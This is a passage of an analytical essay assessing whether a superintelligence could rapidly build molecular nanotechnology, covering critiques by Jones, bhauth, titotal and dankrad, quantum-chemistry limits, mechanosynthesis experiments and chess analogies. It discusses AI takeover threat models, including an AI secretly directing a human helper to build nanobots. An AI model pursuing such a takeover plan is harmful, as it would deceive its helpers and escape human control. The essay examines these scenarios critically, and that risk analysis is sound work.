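At 300 kelvin, *k*_B·*T* is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre then has a typical error of about 0.02 nanometres, and one with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre has an error of about 0.2 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the softer arm typically misses by more than that distance and the stiffer arm by about 13 percent of it.

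Even an error of 13 percent of a bond length may be too large. Suppose an atom goes to the wrong place whenever the tip is more than half a bond length off to either side when the bond forms. The soft arm then fails about 70 percent of the time and the stiff arm about once in 6,500 attempts. At the stiff arm's rate, an assembler arm of four million atoms would have some 600 in the wrong place. Raising the stiffness to 40 newtons per metre halves the error and brings failures below one in ten trillion. Real failure rates also depend on the chemistry, but making the arm a few times stiffer clearly reduces them greatly.

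The stiffness depends on the material and the shape. For a solid round rod fixed at one end, it is 3π*Er*⁴/(4*L*³), where *r* is the radius, *L* is the length and *E* is the material's resistance to stretching. A diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 20 nanometres thick has a stiffness of about 24 newtons per metre. A rod of the same size made from a protein-like material, with about 1/250 of diamond's resistance to stretching, has a stiffness of about 0.1 newtons per metre.

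Thermal motion therefore rules out only floppy arms, so it is an objection to particular designs. A designer can also reduce the error by shortening the arm, since halving its length makes it eight times as stiff, or by cooling it. At four kelvin, thermal motion displaces even the soft arm by only about 0.02 nanometres. It is still unclear whether anyone can make stiff arms. This is a problem for the bootstrap scenario, because its first machines are proteins in warm water, which would have to build the first stiff arm without the help of an existing one.

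Cells can make precise products with soft machinery because nothing has to reach out and hit a distant target. A ribosome holds on to the end of a growing chain, which later folds into shape. Early protein machines could work in the same way, but at some stage the process has to move from folding chains to placing atoms. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones says this change would join two incompatible environments and two incompatible design philosophies, and that he doesn't see how it could happen. He adds that feasibility is hard to judge until somebody makes a concrete proposal.

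Jones accepts that *Nanosystems* sets out the thermal calculation correctly and shows that the error at an arm's tip can be smaller than an atom. He calls this necessary but not obviously sufficient, because the book applies the method to one arm and not to a complex machine. Simulations of such machines usually hold some parts at fixed points, whereas real supports would wobble like the other parts. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already answers Jones's objection rigorously. Jones largely agrees with him about the arm's tip, but stiff arms do not guarantee that hundreds of moving parts will stay synchronized.

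Muireall Prase, an online critic, first calculated that heat would typically move a diamond rod in Drexler's mechanical computer by about 0.7 nanometres, enough to cause errors. When challenged, he conceded that this was wrong if the mechanism worked as described, but he still held that Drexler's figures were too close to quantum limits to be believable. He agreed that a larger and slower version would eventually work, but doubted that it could compete with ordinary transistors. His objection had become one about performance, which is common when a designer can change a machine's size and speed.

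### Surfaces and friction

*Six challenges* also questions whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers of diamondoid gears and bearings have generally assumed that a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. But the atoms on clean surfaces often rearrange into a lower-energy pattern, and researchers have found that some tiny diamond clusters end up with a graphite-like coating. Nearly all of a nanoscale gear is close to a surface, and many of the proposed gears contain strained bonds.

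A part can still be useful if it is slow to rearrange, as diamond is slow to turn into graphite. When a commenter asked about a maximum size, Jones replied that he wasn't sure there was a limit on the number of atoms, but he expected limits on shapes that depart from simple, compact clusters. The objection has to be checked for each shape, so a better designer with better calculations would have a real advantage. The objection could still rule out most of the parts that people have drawn.

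Friction is harder to avoid. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, and many micromachines already fail because their parts seize up. Jones agrees that clean diamond surfaces should slide easily, especially if their crystal patterns do not line up. But he says that where simulations allow a direct comparison, the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* are much too low. Higher friction means more heat, which makes unstable surfaces more likely to rearrange. Every machine with moving parts loses some energy to friction, so the objection applies to any such design, but a designer can reduce the loss by running the machine more slowly. Friction therefore limits how fast and densely packed the machinery can be, but the objection does not show that the machinery cannot run.

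Jones treats all of this as a set of research questions. He wrote that, as a referee, he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would suggest $2 million for preliminary studies and another look in two years. Supporters have also taken the criticisms seriously. The Nanofactory Collaboration says its list of unsolved problems, which it calls "almost certainly incomplete", includes those raised by Jones and by Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with scanning probe microscopes.

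### Vacuum and water

The broadest chemical case comes from the blogger bhauth, who argued in 2023 that there was no point in worrying about "grey goo", runaway replicators that consume the living world. He defines nanobots as self-copying microscopic machines that work in a fundamentally different way from all life and are superior because of it. His argument therefore covers less than molecular nanotechnology as a whole, and he says he does not deny that a superintelligence could take over by other means.

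He argues that a microscopic machine cannot work with or without water. Water dissolves ions, takes part in many reactions and holds most enzymes in shape, and no other liquid does all of this so well. Without a liquid, small parts attract one another and clump together. A vacuum is worse, because the machine must take in raw materials and some gas will always leak in with them. He says pumps to remove the gas would take too much energy and may be impossible.

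The clumping argument is sound for loose parts but weaker for a wheel on an axle or a rod in a channel, which cannot drift into neighbouring parts. Jones's more measured version of the leakage argument is harder to answer. He notes that cells can pump calcium while mostly keeping sodium out, but machinery that a stray molecule of water or oxygen can damage would need more selective pumps. The cell's pumps also depend on flexibility, and *Nanosystems* only roughly sketches a rigid pump.

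The requirement is strict. An ultra-high vacuum, at about 10^-7 pascals, has one gas molecule in roughly every 40,000 cubic microns. To match that, a chamber one micron across would have to be completely empty nearly all the time. Under Jones's post, a commenter proposed filters that meet the industrial "six sigma" standard of 3.4 errors per million. For every billion molecules that reached it, such a filter would let in 3,400 wrong ones. Two filters in a row would let in about 0.01 on average if they failed independently, and reactive surfaces inside could trap the occasional molecule that got through.

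Energy is less of an obstacle than bhauth suggests. The least work needed to move one molecule from that vacuum to ordinary air pressure is *k*_B·*T*·ln(10^12), or about 28 *k*_B·*T*. A cell gets roughly 20 *k*_B·*T* from one molecule of ATP, its standard fuel. A real pump would use more, perhaps much more, but thermodynamics alone does not make pumping require too much energy. bhauth uses "too much energy" to mean too much to compete with ordinary life, which does not make such a machine impossible.

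The strength of the leakage objection also depends on the machine's size. In his 2003 reply to Smalley, Drexler described desktop factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A desktop factory could use large pumps and take in feedstock that ordinary equipment had already purified, whereas a free-living diamond replicator would have to do all its own filtering in seawater or blood. The objection is therefore strong against diamondoid bacteria, the design in Yudkowsky's scenario, and fairly weak against a sealed factory.

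### Reactive fragments and flexible enzymes

Diamond is hard to make at room temperature because its bonds are so stable. To add carbon at that temperature, a tool must start with something much less stable, such as a fragment with unused bonds. According to bhauth, these fragments would destroy any conceivable enzyme, so they require a high vacuum, and no enzyme-like system could plausibly make them. A microscopic machine can't use high temperatures instead, because heat spreads too quickly to keep one spot hot. He also asks how a nanobot with a diamond shell could replicate, since it could not remove carbon from the shell at low temperature.

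The argument is convincing for a machine that has to make diamond in the same watery space as its enzymes. It does not apply to a machine with a separate dry compartment, or to a factory that receives fragments in a protected form from a conventional chemical plant. A possible answer to the question about the shell is that a designer could build the copy with a door or assemble it outside the parent. None of this shows how a free-living machine would turn carbon dioxide into reactive fragments, which remains the hardest part of the objection for Yudkowsky's version.

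His last major objection is that controlled chemistry needs flexible tools. An enzyme changes shape as it grips its target, which lets it use energy from one reaction to drive another. Anything that flexible shakes violently at room temperature, so it cannot be an accurate positioning arm. A rigid arm could be accurate, but in his view it could not drive the reactions or detect whether they had happened. If the machine needs enzymes anyway, it also needs ribosomes to make them, and the arms are then a redundant addition to an ordinary cell.

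Thomas Kwa, a commenter, replied that a machine that places molecules deliberately does not need catalysts that pick them out of a mixture. At first bhauth answered only that this did not follow. Looking back on the post later, he gave his reason, which is that aiming solves only part of the problem. The barrier to a reaction has two components:

Δ*G* = Δ*H* − *T*Δ*S*

Δ*S* is the change in entropy, or disorder, and reflects how unlikely the molecules are to meet in the right arrangement. Δ*H* is roughly the energy needed to stretch and break bonds during the reaction. Holding the molecules in position improves the entropy term but doesn't lower the energy term, which catalysts often have to reduce.

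This is correct but incomplete, because an arm can also push. A force of one billionth of a newton acting over 0.1 nanometres supplies 24 *k*_B·*T*, enough to help a reaction over many energy barriers. Reactive fragments also have low barriers, so Drexler chose one that he says reaches the workpiece along a path with no barrier. This choice means his design needs a vacuum. He handles the problem of checking the result by choosing reactions reliable enough that the machine rarely has to check.

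Kwa answered the point about energy by asking what was wrong with the computer-simulated tool tips for building diamond that bhauth had mentioned. These tips look nothing like enzymes. In reply, bhauth said only that he had already dealt with this in his section on diamond, where he objects that the tips need a high vacuum and highly reactive ingredients. Those difficulties are real, but they do not show that the tips would have to be enzymes.

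The claim that all controlled chemistry needs enzymes is general, so simulated tips are enough to cast doubt on it, though not to refute it. A simulated tip shows that one step might work without an enzyme, but a replicator would need a full set of such steps, including the ones that recharge the tips.

### What if a superintelligence finds something else?

Near the end of his post, bhauth imagines a reader asking what would happen if a superintelligence found something he hadn't thought of. He responds by asking what would happen if it found a way to travel faster than light, unlimited free energy, or a friendly unicorn that grants three wishes.

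The joke's serious point is that "it might find a way" can be said about anything, so it is no evidence that a particular machine is possible. But the joke treats his objections as if they were as well established as the light-speed limit. Relativity applies to every spacecraft, however it works, while most of his objections depend on how the nanobot works.

He also says that he would be "well-positioned to see solutions if any existed", and that if someone a little smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann could invent grey goo, he would at least be able to see how. This is some evidence against simple solutions, because someone who knows the chemistry well and has looked for a way round the obstacles is more likely than most people to notice one. It is much weaker evidence against a solution that combines many unfamiliar parts, which is the kind a much better designer would be most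 useful for finding.

One commenter made this criticism directly, saying that the post tends to assume a single method for each job and then show that the method causes trouble elsewhere, without considering several changes at once. For example, a machine in a vacuum cannot rely on fuel molecules diffusing through water, but it could get power from electricity or a moving shaft, both of which can cross the wall of a sealed chamber. It would then have less need for enzymes, and without enzymes, less need for water. The vacuum would then protect the reactive fragments. A critic who checks one change at a time would reject each of these, much as natural selection does not favor a change that is useless on its own.

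That doesn't show that the combined design works. It still needs clean feedstock, stable parts, a supply of fragments and some way to make the first copy. New combinations can also create new problems. The reply therefore gives us reason to doubt that bhauth has covered the whole design space, but no reason to believe that space contains a solution.

Commenters also disagreed about how bhauth's objections add up. One said that the argument fails if even one or two of its points are wrong. If it depended on ten independent points, each 90 percent likely to be right, the whole would be only about 35 percent likely. Later, bhauth described his arguments as redundant, so that some could fail without changing the conclusion. Both descriptions can be true. One sound objection rules out a particular design even if the others fail, but ruling out every design requires objections that together cover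 all of them, and a single mistake can leave some designs not ruled out.

### What a general objection would have to show

Freitas and Merkle accept that impossibility proofs can be rigorous and useful, and their example is the halting problem in computer science. The task is to write a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody has written one. They could then write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite of what the first predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The first program's prediction is wrong in either case. The proof covers programs that nobody has thought of, because it assumes only that the first program does the task.

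A general objection to nanomachines must identify something every version of the task requires and show from well-tested physics or chemistry that nothing can meet that requirement. It must cover every possible design, as a mathematical proof would, but it can be less strict. It must also not rule out things that already exist. Freitas and Merkle recall early claims that thermal noise or quantum uncertainty made all molecular machines impossible, which would have ruled out living cells. A commenter on bhauth's post made a similar complaint and asked for a formal proof that starts from the basic equation of quantum mechanics and excludes nanotechnology without excluding bacteria. That proof is too much to ask for, since physicists reject perpetual-motion machines without such a derivation, but it is fair to require that the objection not exclude bacteria.

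The best candidate for a limit that binds every designer is the leakage objection to free-living diamond replicators. Any such machine, whatever its parts, has to take in matter from wet, dirty surroundings. To show that leakage rules out every design, a critic would first have to establish the lowest rate at which unwanted molecules can get through a gate that admits enough raw material. The critic would then have to show that leakage at this rate damages the machine faster than any design could repair or replace its parts. Jones and bhauth give good reasons to expect problems at the gate, but neither has calculated these two rates.

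## The case that computing and experiments limit any designer

A third group of critics argues that even if molecular nanotechnology is possible, no designer could reach it quickly by thought alone, because a designer must calculate how new molecules will behave and then test the results in a laboratory. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal makes this case in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an investigation of Yudkowsky's scenario and the research behind it. titotal puts the chance that self-copying diamondoid factories are possible at 10 percent or less, but is more than 95 percent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist if any material is allowed.

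In *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023), the LessWrong user dankrad claims that nobody yet knows enough about nanomachines to design one that works the first time, and that some of the missing knowledge can come only from experiments on the machines themselves. The post takes no position on feasibility.

### Why molecules are hard to calculate

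A molecule's behaviour depends mostly on its electrons. Physicists have known the equation that governs them, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926, but it is hard to solve because electrons repel one another, so physicists cannot solve for each one separately. The exact solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two electrons have a million possible arrangements. The 28 electrons of one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 10^84, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

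Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which gives the amount of electron charge at each point in space. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. In principle, the density is enough to determine the molecule's lowest energy. But the formula for that energy includes a term for the way electrons avoid one another, and nobody knows a usable exact form of that term. Researchers have been looking for a good enough general approximation for over 60 years, according to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), which uses machine learning to find a better one.

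Small errors in energy matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Chemists usually aim for an error below about 0.043 electronvolts (eV), while breaking a typical carbon–carbon bond takes 3 to 4 eV. At room temperature, an error of 0.043 eV in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 0.2 eV changes it more than 2,000-fold. *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026) notes that density functional theory (DFT) is often not accurate enough for quantitative predictions.

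Chemists have a more accurate method, CCSD(T), which many call the gold standard of their field. Its computing time grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, while that of common forms of DFT grows as the cube. If each method could handle some molecule in an hour, a molecule with ten times as many atoms would take about six weeks with DFT and more than 1,100 years with CCSD(T). A million times more computing power would allow molecules 100 times larger with DFT, but only about seven times larger with CCSD(T).

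At cubic scaling, a quantum calculation that takes an hour for 100 atoms would take about seven billion years for the four million in Drexler's assembler arm, but only the atoms near a reaction need such calculations. An engineer can treat the rest of the arm as an elastic solid. A commenter on dankrad's post compares this to electronics, where engineers simulate the flow of charge inside a single transistor in detail and then use a much simpler model of it in the circuit. The computing time therefore depends mainly on how many different reactions the machine uses and how many atoms take part in each.

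The scaling laws also describe particular methods, which people keep improving. *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025) projects that a set of calculations that once took about 1.5 million node-hours (hours on one machine of a computing cluster) would now take about 70,000. In *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025), a study of liquid water, looser settings cut the computing time for the data from 1.6 million processor-hours to about 63,000. With those settings, going from clusters of 13 water molecules to clusters of about 24 increased the computing time fivefold, whereas seventh-power growth would have increased it about 65-fold. The saving comes from treating electrons that are far apart more roughly.

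titotal is surely right that a superintelligence would still need approximations. It is less clear that its approximations would be too crude for this purpose, since nobody has shown how good they can become. Another commenter on dankrad's post sees a vicious circle, in which an AI needs enormous computers to design nanotechnology and needs nanotechnology to build enormous computers. The circle exists only if today's computers are too small, and that depends on the same unknown.

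### Designs that tolerate error

A designer does not need exact answers if the design works in spite of the errors. One of dankrad's commenters makes this point with passages from Drexler's *Radical Abundance*, where Drexler says engineers deal with imperfect knowledge by adding a margin of safety. The same approach can work in chemistry. Suppose a step may go wrong at most once in a trillion attempts. At room temperature, the barrier to the wrong reaction must then be about 0.71 eV higher than the barrier to the right one. If the calculation could be off by 0.2 eV, the designer considers only reactions with a calculated difference of at least 0.91 eV.

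Yudkowsky uses a similar argument in his comment on the post. He says that in 2008 he claimed only that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold if it picked ones that fold in an especially predictable way. He expected natural proteins, which evolution did not select for predictability, to be harder to predict.

A designer can also include backups. A plan with 50 untested steps, each 98 percent likely to go as calculated, has a 36 percent chance of working the first time. With an independent, equally reliable backup for every step, the chance rises to 98 percent.

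Both methods require the designer to know how large the errors are, and the backups must not fail for the same reason as the originals. Researchers usually learn how far to trust an approximation by comparing its results with measurements. Where nobody has measured anything similar, the size of the error is a guess, and a backup calculated by the same method may share the original's mistake. Drexler's own example shows how much engineers rely on tests. He says nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel, because engineers look it up or pull a sample until it breaks. dankrad points out that a new circuit board can work the first time because people have already studied its components thoroughly, and that nanomachines have no such components.

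The designer can fill part of this gap without a laboratory by checking a less computationally demanding method against a more accurate one on small pieces of the machine. That would catch errors in the treatment of electrons, but not problems missing from the model, such as a dirty surface or a damaged tool.

### The diamond mechanosynthesis programme

Freitas and Merkle tried to turn calculations of this kind into working hardware. In the early 2000s they started the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose page *Nanofactory* lists diamond mechanosynthesis as the first of four capabilities a factory would need. The group planned to demonstrate single operations on diamond, assemble complex structures under programmed control, then run many assemblers in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. According to titotal, they expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and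 to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. An estimate on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, put the cost of placing carbon on diamond and building very simple structures at about $5 million over five years, with the caveat that the whole project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

Nearly all of the group's publications were theoretical. titotal discusses a representative paper on a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage with two of its corner atoms replaced by silicon or germanium atoms, which were meant to hold the carbon pair loosely enough to release it.

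In DFT calculations, the pair would readily bond to the surface, because contact lowered the energy by about 3 eV. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the carbon behind then took about 5 eV. An operator could supply that energy by pulling, but the pull could also tear the carbon off the surface, which took about 1 eV less. If random thermal motion alone decided the outcome at room temperature, a 1 eV difference would favour the wrong result by about 6 × 10^16 to one. In simulations of the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed four times out of five and the silicon tool failed every time. The paper's authors thought this was good enough for a proof of concept, but not for manufacturing. They also found that if two tools met, they could fuse, or one could pull hydrogen off the other.

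A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal finds this hard to believe, but does not claim enough expertise in that kind of simulation to reject it. The two papers give different results for a single operation involving two carbon atoms, so simulations are a poor basis for predicting a whole factory. An experiment could have shown which result was right.

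Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. Moriarty did not share Smalley's view that assemblers were impossible. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis". In a 2004 debate, Moriarty raised more practical doubts. He had lost count of the experiments ruined when a molecule stuck permanently to the microscope's tip.

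His team began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with only a few blurred images of the surface. He told titotal that the tip was the main problem. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, which recoats its end with silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. Without clear images, the team could not have told whether an operation had worked. They switched to silicon and succeeded in flipping a tiny mechanical switch on its surface.

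The failure shows little about whether the tool-tip calculations were right, because nobody got far enough to test them. It does show how a project can stall on something the calculations leave out. titotal says that a theorist would easily miss this kind of problem, and that someone without expertise in the subject could hardly have predicted it. A superintelligence would have read all the published work on microscope tips, so it might have foreseen the trouble with diamond, but that would not have produced a clean surface.

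By 2023, the planned date for finishing the third stage, titotal found no sign that anyone had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond in this way. titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

That underestimated the private work. A biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* describes a researcher who joined two of the best-known advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology at Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the company in 2017. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), by researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, reports adding carbon atoms to a clean silicon surface, and removing silicon atoms from it, at chosen positions. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026),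 by Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas, reports building carbon structures on silicon covered with hydrogen.

Both groups of experiments used an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. The tools are molecules of known structure standing on a flat surface, and the probe above them carries the workpiece. This largely avoids Moriarty's problem of a tip whose exact shape nobody knows.

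These results are progress on the first stage of the plan, and they support the defenders' view that changing the material and method can get around an obstacle that looked serious. But they came about eighteen years after Moriarty's team began its experiments, involved silicon instead of diamond, and are still far from a machine that can make its own parts.

### How much time faster thinking saves

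Suppose that a project would take human researchers ten years, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. If a superintelligence thinks *s* times as fast and cuts the waiting by a factor of *e*, the project takes

*T* = 6/*s* + 4/*e* years

Thinking 10,000 times faster reduces the six years to about five hours, but the project still takes four years because of the waiting. If the AI also cuts the waiting tenfold, the total is about five months. To finish within the week Yudkowsky allowed for the bootstrap scenario, it would have to cut the waiting about 210-fold.

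The six and four years are only illustrative, and the split in a real project could be very different. Computer simulations also fall between thinking and waiting. titotal says that high-quality ones can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and a faster mind does not shorten them unless it finds a better method. Still, the example shows why the speed of thought soon stops mattering. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the six years to about three weeks, and nearly all the remaining time is waiting.

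A commenter on titotal's post accepts this framing and asks how much insight, experiment and computing the task would need. He expects insight to come easily to a million superintelligences, so he looks for the limit in experiment and computing. He guesses they have about a 50 percent chance of being able to build some very powerful nanofactory within a few years, and about a 5 percent chance that it would be diamondoid. titotal doubts this, arguing that an AI that relies on human laboratory staff must work at their pace, and that to replace them it must first build an automated laboratory, which would take people several years. The commenter replies that people following an AI's instructions need not work at the usual pace, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two.

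Both admit they are guessing. But even the commenter, who is much more optimistic about what an AI could do, gives his million superintelligences a few years and the help of an obedient country. That is far more than one AI would have if it had a week and the help of one person who does not know what is in the beaker.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to make the limit precise. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, simulates agents that test one hypothesis at a time. An agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

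π = β + (1 − β)*r*

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, their chances of choosing a useful one are 19 percent and 91 percent, so the superintelligent agent progresses nearly five times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches a factor of nine but never exceeds it. In the simulations, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

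The simulation clearly illustrates the bottleneck but is not independent evidence for it, because the limit of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, two numbers that Luuk chose. Every agent also takes the same time over each test, and none can invent a better test, whereas real experimenters can. Twenty well-chosen experiments, each with two possible outcomes, can in principle single out one hypothesis from a million, while testing the hypotheses one by one could take up to a million experiments. Luuk acknowledges that the model does not represent knowledge gained by reasoning alone, which the defenders say a superintelligence would have.

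The better argument, from Luuk's appendix on experiments, is that running many tests in parallel helps only so far, because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. In the bootstrap scenario, a first-stage machine must build the second-stage machine before anyone can test what the second one builds. The appendix's comparison with drug development is weaker. Making a molecule takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years, but trials are slow because illnesses and side effects develop slowly. A single mechanosynthetic operation can be over in a moment. Most of the delay in Moriarty's work came from preparing tips and surfaces, and he has suggested that machine learning could take over some of this, including reshaping the tip and positioning atoms.

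### How far thought can replace experiments

The dispute is therefore about how many experiments a better designer would need, and how many it would have to do one after another. Luuk argues that even discoveries made by reasoning became knowledge only after a test. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, and did not detect it until 2012. But the prediction was already correct in 1964. A designer who only wants a working machine can act on a well-supported prediction without waiting for a separate experiment, because building the machine tests the prediction. How well this works depends on how often such predictions would be wrong.

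Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "That Alien Message" is his best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data. It describes people in a simulated world who receive a few images from the outer universe. They think so much faster than the beings running the simulation that they have ages to study each image. They work out the physics of the outer universe and eventually outwit its inhabitants. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

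The essay argues persuasively that people could learn much more from data they already have. But its apple example is about thinking of a theory, and three frames could not confirm it. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame falls about two centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory typically changes Newton's predictions by around one part in a billion, so the difference here would be smaller than an atom. The camera would not record a difference that small, so no amount of intelligence could recover it from the frames. The superintelligence would need other evidence, although it might find some where people would not think to look.

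Nanotechnology is also a different kind of problem, because the basic laws are already known. The designer has to work out what those laws imply for a particular tool on a particular surface, and to learn facts about that surface that cannot be derived from the laws. Old data can help with the first task if the calculations are good enough, but the second usually requires someone to examine the surface.

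In his comment on dankrad's post, Yudkowsky again answers the sceptics by citing AlphaFold 2's success, and stresses that it did not take a superintelligence. But he also says that AlphaFold found its patterns in an existing database of proteins. Experimenters had spent decades measuring the structures in that database, so the program relied on a very large number of old experiments instead of new ones. Nobody has a comparable database of mechanosynthetic reactions.

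Yudkowsky and Soares expect the testing to be short. This is most believable for the first stage of the bootstrap scenario, which uses proteins, because the records are good and commercial laboratories already make the molecules. Even there, a week leaves time for only two orders, and so one round of corrections, at the 72-hour delivery that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter says some laboratories advertised. A superintelligence could put thousands of variants in each order, which would help a great deal if the only uncertainty were which variant worked.

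The claim is much harder to believe for the later stages, when the machines have to move from soft proteins to hard materials. There the designer has few measurements to learn from, and must build each machine before testing what it makes. Better calculations would reduce failures, perhaps by a lot, but the supplement doesn't estimate how many would remain. Even a few failures at each stage, each taking several days to find and correct, would turn the week into months.

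## What chess does and does not show

Defenders of the nanotechnology scenario often compare a superintelligence to a chess engine. Someone playing a strong engine can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The defenders argue that, similarly, a chemist who can't think of a working nanomachine should not expect a superintelligence to fail too.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

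Yudkowsky calls this mixture of confidence and ignorance Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence and found that he couldn't. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia Yudkowsky helped to found, uses Deep Blue as its main example. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it did by copying them. Its programmers played much worse, so they could not have predicted its moves, but they could still expect it to win. As people grow more confident in a program's strength, they become surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

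The entry makes this more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. At every turn, the observer has the same expectations about either program's next move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found a better move than the observer's favourite, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

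This reasoning is sound, and it explains why "I can't see how anyone would do it" is weak evidence that a much better designer couldn't. But people often confuse "I cannot list its options" with "it has an option that achieves this particular goal". Deep Blue's skill alone shows that its opponents cannot list its options. To conclude that one of those options wins, they must also know that a strong player can win from the position on the board. At the start of a game they know this, because strong players have beaten weaker ones from that position many times. Nobody has comparable experience of designers, strong or weak, building diamondoid replicators.

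The prediction also covers only who wins. It would be safe to bet on Deep Blue against a beginner, but much less safe to bet that it would checkmate with a bishop or win within twenty moves. The comparison therefore gives much more support to the broad claim that a superintelligence would find some way to get what it wanted than to the claim that it would build molecular nanotechnology in a week.

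### What perfect play can and cannot win

For some chess positions, the right answer no longer depends on anyone's judgment. Endgame tablebases record the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. To make one, a computer starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards. It marks the positions from which a player can give checkmate, then the positions from which the opponent cannot avoid one of those, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked positions are draws. No player, however intelligent, can improve on these results against a perfect defence.

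Tablebases have shown that chess experts who know every rule of the game can still be badly wrong about what the rules allow. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight seemed able to hold out against a king and two bishops, and for more than a century experts generally thought the defender could draw this ending. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated it completely and found that the bishops generally win, although capturing the knight can take up to 66 moves. Defenders of nanotechnology think chemists are making the same kind of mistake.

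For the ending with two knights against a lone king, by contrast, the tablebases confirmed what human players had long known, that the attacker cannot force checkmate. Checkmate positions exist, but just before the final check, the defender either can still move to a safe square or has no legal move, which is stalemate and counts as a draw. Even the best engine can win this ending only if the defender blunders.

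With a single bishop against a lone king, there is no checkmate position. This is like a machine that a law of nature forbids. The two knights are more like a machine that could exist but that nobody can reach, and the two bishops are like one that takes longer to build than the time allowed. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The authorities allowed extra moves for the two bishops for some years and then dropped the exception, so the longest of Thompson's wins are now draws in a tournament. Similarly, a bootstrap scenario might be achievable in ten years but impossible in a week.

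Small changes to a position can also reverse the verdict. If the defender against two knights also has a pawn, the knights can sometimes win, because the defender can move the pawn instead of being stalemated. An expert who rejected this ending because it resembled the drawn ending without the pawn would be wrong.

Some human verdicts do hold against far stronger players. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White's extra rooks achieve nothing, because Black can keep moving the king instead of capturing them. A human can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish, a chess engine rated more than 800 points above the best human ever, evaluates it as winning for White until its calculation comes close to the fifty-move limit. The post reasonably concludes that an AI could defeat people without being better than them at everything.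 The human verdict is reliable here because the reason for the draw applies to all of White's moves, so the person doesn't need to find the best one. Kling and Horwitz's verdict lasted because nobody had found a way through, which is a much weaker reason to trust it.

### Starting with less material

Chess also offers evidence on how far ability can make up for a bad start. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and overtook Stockfish in less than a day of training. In 1,200 games against Stockfish, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. Most games between strong engines are draws, and Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* takes this as a sign that perfect play leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If it does, even AlphaZero could win from the starting position only when its opponent made a mistake.

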